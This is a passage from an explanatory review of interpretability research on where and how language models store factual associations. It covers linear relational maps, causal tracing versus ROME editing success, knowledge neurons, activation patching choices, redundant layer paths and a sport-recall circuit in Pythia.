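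They also compressed the 47 matrices for GPT-J, which take up 788 million numbers when stored separately, into a shared representation with fewer than a million. This representation outperformed maps derived from Jacobians, which averaged 41 percent. But the team trained it directly on the correct answers, so part of its advantage may come from memorizing them. On held-out subjects in a larger set of 79 relations, it scored 42 percent, compared to 30 percent for always guessing the most common answer. It could also produce maps for unseen relations, but only when the training set contained a relation so similar that its map would have worked just as well.

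### Why some relations work better than others

Rohweder and colleagues tested whether a relation is easier to decode when the attribute is prominent in the subject's vector. They measured prominence without naming the relation. For people, they put other people's names into the prompt "___ is known for", computed the Jacobians $J_i$ and averaged them. Applied to Curie's vector $s$, this gives

$$\mathrm{lens}(s) = \operatorname{mean}_i\,(J_i\, s)$$

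The output vectors then rank all tokens. A high rank for "physicist" would mean that Curie's profession is among the things the model is likely to output about her. In a second version, the researchers subtracted each reference person's vector from hers before multiplying, which highlights what sets her apart from them.

They compared this ranking with the faithfulness of the corresponding LREs for 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. The rank correlation was 0.74 for the version with subtraction and 0.77 for the version without. Controlling for answer frequency and the number of subjects that share each answer did not weaken the correlation. In six other models, the correlation for the version with subtraction was between 0.43 and 0.69. The attributes rate, which Geva and colleagues used to measure enrichment, did not predict faithfulness, and its correlation with faithfulness was negative in most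 models.

The lens and the LRE both use Jacobians of the same network, and their outputs are compared to the same answers, so part of the correlation could reflect how close to linear the network is for a given type of entity. Rohweder and colleagues also measured prominence independently, by letting the model write freely about each subject. Across 14 relations, the more often this text mentioned an attribute, the more often the lens ranked it among the top five tokens (a correlation of 0.57). This suggests that the lens measures prominence, but not that prominence causes an LRE to work.

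Occupations were not very prominent by either measure. The model's text mentioned them for 25 percent of people, and the lens ranked them in the top five for 12 percent. People with a more prominent occupation tended to have a worse LRE result (a correlation of −0.39). One reason may be that the model confuses people with similar names. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top token was the start of a word like "whistleblower", apparently because of a law firm called Thommessen. In such cases, the vector at the name position may not represent the intended person.

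Relations with very few or very many answers also departed from the trend. When asked for a person's university, the model gave "University" as its first token for 54 of 91 people. A map can match that token without distinguishing one university from another. The father and mother relations, which have many possible answers, had lower faithfulness than their prominence predicted.

### What a linear map leaves open about the computation

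The Jacobian used to estimate $W_r$ combines every route by which the name's vector affects the final position, and no single component of GPT-J contains $W_r$ itself. A head could carry "physicist" forward (extraction), or a later MLP layer could add it (argument passing). Both could produce similar Jacobians, so a faithful LRE doesn't show which one occurred.

A linear map that works for new people is evidence against one version of argument passing, in which later layers look up each person individually. Suppose a later MLP layer stored Marie Curie's profession in neurons that respond only to her. These neurons would be inactive for the eight people used to compute the map. Because the map is computed from derivatives, and inactive neurons contribute almost nothing to them, it would miss her profession. If the map works for many new people, the information that distinguishes physicists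 from painters is probably already in their vectors. For occupation, Hernandez and colleagues took these vectors from layer 8 of GPT-J's 28 layers. Individual lookup in later layers would also explain why the maps fail for fathers and chief executives, although other nonlinear mechanisms could cause the same failures.

An LRE also doesn't explain how the attribute got into the vector, since it starts from a layer where much of the enrichment may already have happened. Rohweder and colleagues point out that MLP layers could first look up the attributes and add them to the name's vector, and the model could then read them from that vector linearly. The lookup and linear accounts would then describe different stages of the same process.

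### A theorem about attributes stored in the subject's vector

Ravfogel and colleagues studied how large a transformer's vectors need to be if training can shape the subject vectors to contain the facts. Their toy setting has $N$ subjects, $R$ relations and a pool of $N$ attributes that all relations share. Each relation assigns every subject a different attribute. They proved that a one-layer transformer with a small MLP can answer every question correctly if its vectors have

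$$d = 6R\log_2 N + 1$$

entries. The number of neurons in the MLP also grows only in proportion to $R \log N$.

In the proof, each attribute has a code of $6\log_2 N$ entries, all of them $1$ or $-1$. The dot product of a code with itself is $6\log_2 N$. Ravfogel and colleagues show that one can choose the codes so that the dot product of any two different ones is at most $4.5\log_2 N$, so the correct attribute always has the highest score. A subject's vector is a stack of the codes of its $R$ attributes, with one more entry reserved for the number of the relation. Attention adds the subject's vector to the relation's vector. For each block $v_\ell$ of the stack, the MLP then computes

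$$[v_\ell - f_\ell]_+ - [-v_\ell - f_\ell]_+ \qquad \text{with } f_\ell = 2\,|\ell - j|$$

where $j$ is the requested relation and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. For the requested block, $f_\ell$ is zero and the code passes through unchanged. For all others, $f_\ell$ is at least 2, which is larger than any entry of the code, so both terms are zero.

Suppose Curie's first block is $(1, -1)$ for "physicist" and her second is $(-1, -1)$ for "Warsaw". When the prompt is about relation 1, her profession, the first block stays $(1, -1)$ and the second becomes $(0, 0)$.

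Attention heads can also do the selecting. In a second construction, the transformer has no MLP and has one head for each relation, and each head reads only its own block, as in selective extraction. If every attribute belongs to just one subject and one relation, no selection is necessary, because adding the subject's vector to the relation's vector can directly produce the attribute's vector.

The theorem assumes one token per entity, prompts with only a subject and a relation, and no normalization. It also assumes that no two subjects share an answer to the same question, but many people share a profession. It shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them.

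With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, the formula gives vectors of 1,153 entries, and the model needs one for every subject. Ravfogel and colleagues note that the total parameter count is similar to that of constructions that store facts in the weights, because the facts have moved into the embeddings. This is unavoidable, since 16 random assignments of 4,096 attributes contain a fixed amount of information, wherever the model stores it. Storing the facts in embeddings saves computation, because the model looks up one subject's vector at a time but has to multiply by its MLP weights for every token.

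### What the trained toy models learned

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained one-layer transformers on such random facts about 4,096 subjects. When training could change the subject vectors, 128 entries were enough for up to 16 relations. With fixed random subject vectors, the model needed 512 entries for 16 relations. Linear maps recovered the attributes almost perfectly from learned vectors but only at chance level from fixed ones.

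To test whether the MLP stored the facts, the team froze it and drew new random facts. They then used the linear maps to compute new subject vectors that encoded each subject's new attributes. The model answered many of the new questions correctly without further training, whereas an MLP that had memorized the old facts should have failed. Models trained with fixed subject vectors scored near chance on the same test, so the result depends on how the model learned.

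Models whose vectors were too small tended to answer with another attribute of the right subject. With 48-entry vectors and 16 relations, a model answered 59 percent of the questions correctly, and 84 percent of its errors were of this kind, compared to 0.37 percent expected by chance. An example would be answering "Warsaw" when asked for Curie's profession. Real models can rule out some of these errors because the question calls for a different type of answer.

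For a chain of $k$ relations, such as "the mother of the wife of $x$", Ravfogel and colleagues proved that answering in one step requires a much larger model than answering step by step. Their one-step constructions need either vectors with about $R^k \log N$ entries, enough to hold every possible chain, or an MLP with about $NR$ neurons. A lower bound shows that these sizes are close to unavoidable. If the model writes out each intermediate answer, it can look up that entity's vector for the next step, so vectors with about $R\log N + k$ entries are enough.

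### Attributes in the vectors of pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues also trained linear probes on five pretrained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained one probe per relation to map the name's vector to the output vector of the attribute's first token. This is a harder target than the final-layer vector that Hernandez and colleagues used. For people, the relations were occupation, religion, gender, main language, and century, city and country of birth. On average across these relations, the probes ranked the correct token first for 58 to 66 percent of people outside the training set, depending on the model.

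Occupation and religion were among the harder relations in Qwen3-14B, while gender and country of birth were easier. The facts came from a dataset compiled with the language model Claude. To rule out artefacts, the team repeated the test on an independent dataset from Wikipedia and Wikidata, using only facts that the models knew. The probes were right 53 to 55 percent of the time, compared to 14 to 18 percent for a baseline that always gives the most common answer.

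In most cases, probes did best in the second half of the network. On the people dataset, they already had some success with the input vectors. Those vectors could allow this even without encoding facts about individuals, because a name can suggest a person's gender or language. The improvement in later layers fits gradual enrichment better than a version of the toy model in which all facts are in the input vectors. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is only correlational. They did not repeat the frozen-MLP test on those models, so it is unknown whether the layers that read from the name act as a general selector.

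### Whether each attribute has its own direction

Being able to read two attributes separately does not mean that one can change them separately. Suppose a vector contains a profession along the direction $(1, 0)$ and a birthplace along $(1, 1)$. A person with strength 2 for the profession and 3 for the birthplace then has the vector

$$2\,(1, 0) + 3\,(1, 1) = (5, 3)$$

The profession's strength is the first entry minus the second, and the birthplace's strength is the second entry. The shortest change that raises the profession's strength to 4 adds $(1, -1)$ and gives $(6, 2)$, which also lowers the birthplace's strength to 2. Adding $(2, 0)$ instead gives $(7, 3)$ and leaves the birthplace's strength unchanged, but it is a larger change.

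A pseudoinverse gives the shortest edit of this kind within the directions it uses, so the edit can disturb other attributes. For example, an edit that changes Curie's occupation to painter might also change her birthplace. Hernandez and colleagues measured whether the new answer appeared and read some of the text that followed, but did not measure the effects on other facts about the same subject.

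Ravfogel and colleagues edited the subject's vector in their toy models to change one attribute, then checked whether the model changed its answer about that attribute and kept its answers to all other questions the same. Models with large enough vectors did well on both checks, especially when the edits used only the strongest directions of each linear map.

Huang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called RAVEL to test this view in pretrained models. An intervention scores well if it changes one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as its language. In Llama 2 7B, the most successful method learned directions spread across many neurons and was trained both to change the target attribute and to leave the others unchanged. The benchmark rates methods for finding such directions, so a low score can mean either that the attributes overlap or that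 the method failed to separate them.

The results on LREs suggest that related attributes overlap. If one map can extract the country from several kinds of subjects, and the subject-dependent parts for capitals and largest cities are partly interchangeable, the model probably doesn't have a separate direction for every relation. Rohweder and colleagues found another example with native languages. For 61 French speakers, the token "French" had a median rank of 47 when they subtracted the vectors of eight people who did not speak French, but its rank fell to 665 when they subtracted those of eight other French speakers. The subtracted part decoded to tokens such as "La", "Une" and "fils" rather than "French". The direction for a person's native language therefore seems to overlap with a broader set of associations with France.

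## Does the place where a fact can be disrupted show where it is stored?

Much of the evidence for the lookup account comes from interventions, but changing an MLP layer can change the model's answer even if that layer doesn't store the fact. Suppose layer 5 adds "physicist" to the vector for the name "Marie Curie" and layer 12 adds nothing about her profession. Editing layer 12 to add a strong "painter" signal whenever the name is Marie Curie will still change the answer. The edit only requires that layer 12's input distinguishes her from other people and that later components use its output. Researchers who see the model stop answering "physicist" may therefore wrongly infer that layer 12 stores her profession. Conversely, layer 5 may store the fact even if removing its output has no effect, because another layer may have compensated for the loss.

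### Tracing results and editing success

If causal tracing shows which layers store a fact, editing should work best in those layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this prediction on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact, they measured how much of the lost probability came back when they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers. They then used ROME, the rank-one editing method, on one layer at a time, trying nine layers in all. They scored each edit by

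$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{P_{\text{edited}}(o') - P(o')}{1 - P(o')}$$

where $o'$ is the new answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of it.

At layer 6, the default for ROME in GPT-J, the correlation between the tracing effect and the score was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8 percent. GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and other measures of success gave similar results.

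The weak correlation is partly a ceiling effect. The average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the ceiling is also a problem for the inference from editing to storage, because a method that succeeds at almost every layer can't identify one layer as the store. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, and the edits still worked.

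Hase and colleagues also tried editing tasks that resemble tracing more closely, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing effects explained at most an additional 3.2 percent of the variance. The relationship was clearest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the name, the same input that tracing uses.

They argue that tracing still shows where the model carries information about a fact, even if an edit works best somewhere else. They also point out that tracing correctly identified the last token of the name as important, and that ROME works better there, on average, than at other tokens. Their tentative explanation for the mismatch between tracing and editing is that many layers could store a given fact but only some do.

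Newer comparisons give mixed results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and editing success was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, although tracing agreed with two other localization methods in both. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that layers and words with larger tracing effects also gave better edits. These studies compare layers using averages over many facts, whereas Hase and colleagues compared individual facts. Tracing could therefore help choose a good layer to edit but still fail to show where a particular fact is stored.

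Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B on this basis. *Moir* (2026) also chooses its layers this way, and reports that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. The prompt's wording can also move the peak. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), three prompts that lead from the Eiffel Tower to Paris peaked at layers 16, 12 and 20. These examples are too few to show how common such shifts are, but a fact stored in one layer should not move when the prompt changes.

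### Why an edit can work where the fact is absent

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how a patch that replaces only one direction of a vector can change an answer through a route the model does not normally use. Suppose an MLP layer has two neurons. Neuron 1 distinguishes Marie Curie from Frida Kahlo, but the layer's second matrix multiplies it by zero. Neuron 2 would raise the score of "physicist", but it is inactive for both women. Curie's activations are $a_C = (2, 0)$ and Kahlo's are $a_K = (0, 0)$.

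Now a researcher patches Curie's value into Kahlo's run along the direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$a_K + (v \cdot a_C - v \cdot a_K)\,v = (0, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (1, 1)$$

Neuron 2 is now active, so "physicist" becomes more likely in Kahlo's run. The patch switches on this dormant pathway because the two runs differ in neuron 1. Replacing both activations with Curie's gives $(2, 0)$ and has no effect, because neuron 2 is also inactive in Curie's run. The patch's effect therefore doesn't show that the direction $v$ carries the profession.

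Makelov and colleagues found directions like this for real facts, using an optimization method that searches for effective patches. Patching along them could make a model name another landmark's city. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that the second matrix ignores. Replacing all of the layer's activations also had almost no effect.

They then showed that ROME edits in many middle layers of GPT-2 XL are approximately equivalent to an intervention on one such direction. ROME should therefore work in many MLP layers whether or not they contain the fact, which would explain the results of Hase and colleagues. This finding also weakens an argument by Meng and colleagues, who inferred storage from the fact that ROME's edits carry over to paraphrases and have little effect on other subjects. ROME's key depends on the subject's name, so an edit can apply to Pierre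 Curie under many wordings without affecting other physicists. This can happen in any layer that distinguishes his name from others, even if the layer never stored "physics".

None of this shows that the middle layers lack the facts. Makelov and colleagues also consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the illusion, because information from earlier layers has to pass through that stream.

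Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem outside factual recall. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, using a probe to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads. A simple edit that shifted each selected head's output in a fixed direction made the answers more truthful, whereas the same kind of edit to random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did as well as the selected one. Of 24 randomly chosen heads edited one at a time, five were as effective as fine-tuning the whole model. A general trait such as truthfulness may be easier to change from many places than one person's profession, so the result doesn't transfer directly to factual recall. It does show that a comparison with random locations can wrongly make the selected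 ones look special if the edit is poor.

### Do knowledge neurons contain knowledge?

Dai and colleagues identified a few neurons for each fact and changed the model's answers by altering them. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, used the same search on grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for singular determiners such as "this" and another for plural ones such as "these". Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of "two" and "several", and of "scattered", an adjective that often precedes plural nouns but doesn't require them. The grammar neurons were in the same upper layers as the fact neurons, and the search isolated them about as sharply.

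Changing these neurons shifted probabilities but rarely changed the model's choice. On four grammar tests, suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 percentage points. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the neuron-editing method produced the new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

Niu and colleagues also tested whether ROME's edits carry over to related wordings. If an edit changes a philosopher's field of work to linguistics, the model should also call him a linguist. In GPT-2 XL, the edits changed the field in 99.82 percent of cases, but they carried over to the occupation much less often. Edits also failed to carry over to reversed questions, as Meng and colleagues had already found. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

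These tests are better evidence about what the layers store than about where they store it. A memory with one entry for a person's field and another for her occupation would fail the first test, and a memory that looks up facts by name would fail the second. Both failures are consistent with the lookup account if its "facts" are narrow associations between a name and particular words. Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues that tracing a fact to a layer does not reliably show where to edit it. Hase and colleagues doubt that a better understanding of the mechanism will improve editing, but Niu and colleagues expect progress from studying attention and MLP layers together.

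*Darkness Visible* (2026) goes further and argues that knowledge neurons route information that attention supplies. It repeated Dai and colleagues' search on 20 prompts and found eight neurons that each scored highly on at least 16 of them, although the answers were as different as "Paris" and "Jupiter". Setting the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each prompt to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, apparently because these neurons make words such as "the" more likely. The search finds neurons that strongly influence the answer, but a neuron can do this without storing anything about the subject. However, Dai and colleagues kept only about four neurons per fact, and zeroing them in their BERT experiments lowered the right answer's probability. The results may conflict because *Darkness Visible* used a different model and selected neurons less strictly.

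Other critics accept that facts are stored in neurons, but not that each fact has a fixed location. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) finds that many facts don't have one stable set of neurons, and proposes that the relevant neurons depend on the query. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) suggests that individual neurons have limited effects because each fact is spread over many of them.

Defenders of the lookup account also have newer evidence. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that respond to one entity at the last token of its name. When the researchers reversed the sign of such a neuron's activation and scaled it, the model lost facts about that entity, while its recall for other entities stayed close to normal. Activating a single neuron was often enough to bring back facts about the entity. The effect is specific to the entity and occurs at its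 name, as the lookup account predicts, but a neuron that identifies Marie Curie without storing facts about her could also produce it. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) still treats the probing and editing studies as strong evidence that MLP layers store facts. Given the results above, the editing studies are weaker evidence for that claim than they once seemed.

### How the choice of measure moves the site

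The site that tracing identifies also depends on how researchers damage the prompt and score the answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared several options on GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

When Zhang and Nanda added noise to the name, as Meng and colleagues had done, they found the familiar peak in the MLP layers around layer 16. The clear peak disappeared when they instead swapped the name for another landmark's. Across settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with a swap. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disturbs the model's normal operation. Unlike a swap, noise also removes what the two subjects have in common, such as being landmarks.

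The score matters because probability is not proportional to the logits. Suppose that "physicist" and "painter" are the only possible answers and $D$ is the lead of "physicist" in logits:

$$P(\text{physicist}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-D}}$$

If restoring a component raises $D$ from −4 to −2, the probability rises by 10 percentage points. If it raises $D$ from −1 to 1, the probability rises by 46 points, although the change in logits is the same. Measuring probability can also miss components that lower the correct answer's score, because probability can't fall below zero.

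Zhang and Nanda measured how much the last token of the name stands out by dividing the total MLP effect at that token by the total at the name's middle tokens.

| Damage to the name | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swap with another name | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise and the logit difference, the middle tokens mattered more than the last one.

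Restoring several layers at once also affects how sharp the peak looks. In Meng and colleagues' setting, the peak was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may work together, or the restored block may keep out corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them. Such a peak therefore measures the combined effect of a group of layers, not the effect of the layer at its centre.

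Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping names rather than adding noise, measuring the logit difference rather than probability, and testing single layers before several at once. They don't claim that the results with noise are wrong. In some arithmetic tasks, swapping produced the sharper peak. For factual recall, however, using probability made the last token of the name stand out more, and restoring several layers at once sharpened the peak across layers. Noise also produced a sharper peak across layers than swapping did, but it made the last token stand out less.

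### The layers that one answer needs

Hochman and colleagues tried to find out which layers must process an entity's name for the model to answer correctly. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 CounterFact prompts each, replacing names instead of adding noise. Their main example is the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for which the correct answer is "German".

The first operation, lock, applies the freezing test described in the section on staged retrieval to every token of Merkel's name. The model answers "German" when the vectors come from layer 9, but answers with a word like "The" when they come from too early a layer. The earliest layer that worked averaged 4.61 in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen.

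The second operation, isolate, finds which layers up to that point the name can skip. It uses a second prompt in which Bill Gates replaces Merkel and the answer is "English". The search feeds the input vectors for "Angela Merkel" directly into a later layer and gives the skipped layers Gates's vectors, so any head that reads from the name in a skipped layer gets information about Gates. The model answers "German" when the search jumps straight to layer 4 but "English" when it jumps to layer 5, so layer 4 is the first step of the path. The search then takes the output of layer 4 and again jumps as far as it can, this time to layer 8. It stops when locking the current vectors gives the right answer.

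The resulting paths averaged 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the input vectors as one step. About 33 percent of the paths in Llama and 79 percent in Qwen skipped at least one layer, and the average Llama path skipped only 0.7 layers. Hochman and colleagues call the process non-contiguous, which describes Qwen better than Llama.

When the search continued beyond the point identified by that lock, it found a different path that also worked in 80.1 percent of cases in Llama and 82.7 percent in Qwen. These paths were longer (9.47 and 10.47 steps) and ended much later, on average after layers 13.93 and 18.06. In about a third of cases, the beginning of the main path could also be combined with the end of the alternative one.

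Finally, they tested whether the vectors at the end of a path are enough for the model to give the answer. The table shows how often it failed.

| Vectors at the name | Llama, main path | Llama, alternative path | Qwen, main path | Qwen, alternative path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct path, then another entity in all later layers | 99.5% | 94.95% | 99.4% | 94.35% |
| Another entity first, then the end vectors in all later layers | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.05% | 76.85% |
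| End vectors in the path layers and all later layers, another entity in skipped layers | 34.45% | 48.25% | 53.2% | 64.55% |
| End vectors in every layer | 37% | 61.95% | 62.65% | 78.65% |

The first row shows that the model still needs the right entity at the name after the path ends. In the second row, the model receives only the end state of the path and fails about half the time on main paths, although lock succeeded with vectors from the same point when the earlier layers were intact. Heads in those layers may have already carried something about Merkel to later words, or they may now be carrying misleading information about Gates. Failures remain common in the last row, which has no information about Gates, so such interference is probably not the whole explanation. But that test feeds early layers vectors they never normally receive, which could itself cause failures.

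A further test supports early transfer. In 50.1 percent of the main paths in Llama and 63.8 percent in Qwen, at least one path layer had to pass information about the entity to later positions. In about 15 percent of all paths, layer 0 had to do this. Attention heads at layer 0 read only the input vectors of the name's tokens, so they can pass on the tokens themselves or whatever the heads' own matrices associate with those tokens, but not an attribute that an MLP layer has yet to look up.

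### How far the redundancy result goes

Hochman and colleagues conclude that the model stores a fact across several layers and can compute it in more than one way. The experiments show clearly that one layer is seldom enough. They are weaker evidence about where the fact is stored, because a path also includes combining "Angela" and "Merkel" into a representation of one person. For example, four layers could combine the names and a fifth could hold the fact. The operations also replace the input to whole layers, so they don't separate the effects of attention and MLPs.

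The search greedily takes the longest possible jump at every step. A shorter first jump might allow a longer second one, so the search can miss shorter paths. It can also miss other alternatives, so Hochman and colleagues regard their estimate of redundancy as a lower bound.

That bound applies to paths that can work under intervention. It is unknown whether the model uses the alternative paths in a normal run, and Hochman and colleagues say they could be leftovers from training. Where the alternative paths end also depends on the method. When the skipped layers received the path's latest vectors instead of another entity's, the alternative paths ended after layers 17.73 and 20.87 on average, three to four layers later than before, while the main paths barely changed.

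Hochman and colleagues take Lock's success to mean that the attribute is fully available at the name. But a locked vector might only identify Angela Merkel, while later layers at the final position, which keep running during the test, turn her identity into "German", as in argument passing. When Hochman and colleagues used Patchscopes to check whether the model could reconstruct the full name from the path's vectors, it could do so for only 12.9 percent of the main paths in Llama and 9.1 percent in Qwen. This doesn't rule out argument passing, because a vector could be specific enough to select Merkel's language without allowing the model to spell her name.

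They also suggest that Hase and colleagues found a mismatch because an edit works in any layer that performs a necessary step, whether or not that layer holds the fact. They didn't edit any facts to test this. ROME succeeded at nearly every tested layer of GPT-J, including layer 25 of 28, and these layers are unlikely to all perform a necessary step at the name. The explanation by Makelov and colleagues fits this result better because it doesn't require the edited layer to matter in a normal run.

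### What each account has to revise

The lookup account can no longer rely on successful edits to show where a fact was stored, or on tracing peaks to place it in one layer. Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any single middle layer could hold a whole fact now has little support. A version of the account in which several MLP layers each contribute at the name is still tenable, and it matches the motivation for MEMIT. None of these experiments shows that attention stores the facts instead.

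The main problem for the staged account is the order of events. If layers on the path already pass information about Merkel to later words, extraction sometimes starts before the vector at the name is finished. The early end of processing is consistent with enrichment, but lock can't confirm that the attribute is there. In most of the prompts the relation came before the name, so the experiments don't test whether the name's vector contains many attributes before the relation is given.

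The additive account is the least affected, since it is based on logits and already includes contributions from several components. But it measures contributions at the final position, which don't show where the information originated. Removing a component can also make it look unimportant if others compensate. For example, the small loss from removing subject heads on sport prompts doesn't prove that the model makes little use of them in a normal run.

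A linear map may read information in a vector even if the model does not use that information. Hernandez and colleagues changed attributes by editing the name's vector, but such an edit can succeed even if the model normally obtains the answer in another way. They edited the residual stream, where the illusion described by Makelov and colleagues is less likely. The linear account is harder to reconcile with the finding that, in about half the cases, the vectors at the end of the main path did not produce the answer without the right vectors in earlier layers. A linear map from a single vector may predict the answer in these cases too, but it leaves out part of what the model needs to produce it.

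## Can the lookup be read neuron by neuron or feature by feature?

Interventions on whole layers can show that MLP layers at the name matter, but not how those layers turn "Marie Curie" into "physicist". For that, researchers have to look inside the layers, at single neurons or extracted features. *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan, Kramár and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2023) is a detailed attempt to do this for how Pythia-2.8b recalls which sport an athlete plays, a relation close to a person's profession.

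### A simplified circuit for athletes

The team selected 1,500 athletes from Wikidata who played baseball, basketball or American football and whose correct sport the model gave a probability above 50 percent. A typical prompt was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". It came after one worked example about golf, included to get the model to answer with a sport without favouring any of the three. The selection may include some lucky guesses, though the 50 percent threshold makes them rarer.

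The researchers then replaced parts of the model with simpler ones and checked how often the result still picked the right sport out of three. They began at the end of the computation. Patching showed that a small number of attention heads directly affect the answer and that these heads mostly attend to the name position. The most important one, head 20 in layer 16, also reads from the name position while at that position, and other important heads later use what it adds there. The team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with one linear step:

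$$s(t) = x W^{h} \cdot u_t$$

Here $x$ is the vector at the name position, $W^h$ is this head's matrix and $u_t$ is a sport's output vector. Accuracy fell only from 100 to 98 percent. The formula uses the model's own weights and not a trained probe, so its accuracy can't come from fitting a training set of athletes and their sports. The result favours extraction over argument passing for these athletes, since the sport is already in the name's vector.

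The same formula also works on vectors from earlier layers. After layer 6 of 32, it gave the right sport for about 90 percent of athletes, and accuracy levelled off around layer 8. It still worked fairly well when the prompt contained only the name, so the model looks up the sport whether or not earlier words suggest it will be useful. Replacing all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages reduced accuracy only slightly.

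For two-token names, the team also simplified the first two layers by holding their attention weights constant and replacing the output of MLP layer 1 with its average. The input to layer 2 is then the sum of a vector for the first name, a vector for the surname and a constant. MLP layers 2 to 6 perform the lookup on this sum.

| Version of the model | Correct sport |
|---|---|
| Full model (the team selected athletes it gets right) | 100% |
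| Linear step from layer 16 | 98% |
| Linear step after layer 6 | about 90% |
| The same, with only the name as input and no attention from layer 2 onwards | 85% |
| The same, with more MLP layers before the linear step | up to 94% |
| Sum of two name vectors, then MLP layers 2 to 6 (two-token names only) | 86% |

The last figure comes from a different, filtered set of names, so it is not directly comparable with the others. Guessing would give about 33 percent. The circuit supports the lookup account better than editing does, because MLP layers at the name produce the sport with little contribution from attention once the name's tokens have been combined.

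### Why adding up the names is not enough

The two name vectors do not determine the sport by themselves. Suppose a model scored "physicist" by adding a number for the first name to a number for the surname. For any such score $S$,

$$S(\text{Marie Curie}) + S(\text{Albert Einstein}) = S(\text{Marie Einstein}) + S(\text{Albert Curie})$$

If the score is high for both physicists, it must be high for at least one of the two invented people. To avoid this, the network needs a unit that responds only when both parts of a name are present, which is a logical AND. One neuron can compute it:

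$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{Marie} + \text{Curie} - 1)$$

Each word counts as 1 if it is in the name and 0 otherwise. The neuron's activation is 1 for Marie Curie and 0 for Marie Einstein or Pierre Curie.

A model with one such neuron for every person would soon run out of neurons. It can save some through superposition, which means representing more features than there are neurons or dimensions by letting each neuron take part in several features. For example, one neuron could serve both physicists and another could serve Curie and Frida Kahlo:

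$$n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{Marie} + \text{Albert} + \text{Curie} + \text{Einstein} - 1)$$

$$n_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{Marie} + \text{Frida} + \text{Curie} + \text{Kahlo} - 1)$$

Neuron $n_2$ has the flaw described above and also responds to "Marie Einstein". But $n_2 + n_3$ is 2 for Marie Curie and at most 1 for every other combination of these names, so the two neurons together identify her even though each is ambiguous alone.

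Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, found a real case of this in the Pythia models. They searched for neurons that respond to "social security" but not to other phrases containing "social" or "security". The neurons they found also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. But the summed activations of three of them separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed. The experiment covered 21 compound words, and it shows how early layers can recognize a phrase but doesn't show how they attach facts to it.

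### Neurons that recognize a person in one step

The Google DeepMind team tested two hypotheses about MLP layers 2 to 6. One, called single-step detokenization, is that each neuron computes ANDs like the ones above directly from the name's tokens and outputs every fact the model has learned about the people whose names activate that neuron. Several neurons would activate for each person, and their outputs would add up to the right facts while the wrong ones mostly cancelled out.

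If this hypothesis were true, the five layers could work without using each other's results. The team cut the connection between each pair of layers by replacing what one passed to the other with an average. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut connections from layer 2. That alone does not refute the hypothesis, because layer 2 might do something trivial, such as always doubling the surname's vector, and later layers might have adapted to it.

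Single-step detokenization also implies that the same neurons should matter for all facts about a person. The team found nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan, removed each neuron's variable contribution in turn and measured how the probability of each correct answer changed. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. The one exception was a moderate correlation between the year he entered the NBA and the year of an Olympic Games he played in, perhaps because both answers are years. This is evidence against neurons that each output all of a person's facts, but it comes from one athlete. It is also compatible with Beckmann's version of the lookup account, in which a person's feature does not need its own neuron. A pattern across many neurons could represent Jordan as a whole even if each neuron adds to some facts and subtracts from others.

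A more direct test asked where the model computes the AND. Let $A$ stand for the first name "Michael", $B$ for the surname "Jordan", and a bar for any other name. The team calculated what they call the non-linear excess of a neuron's value $n$:

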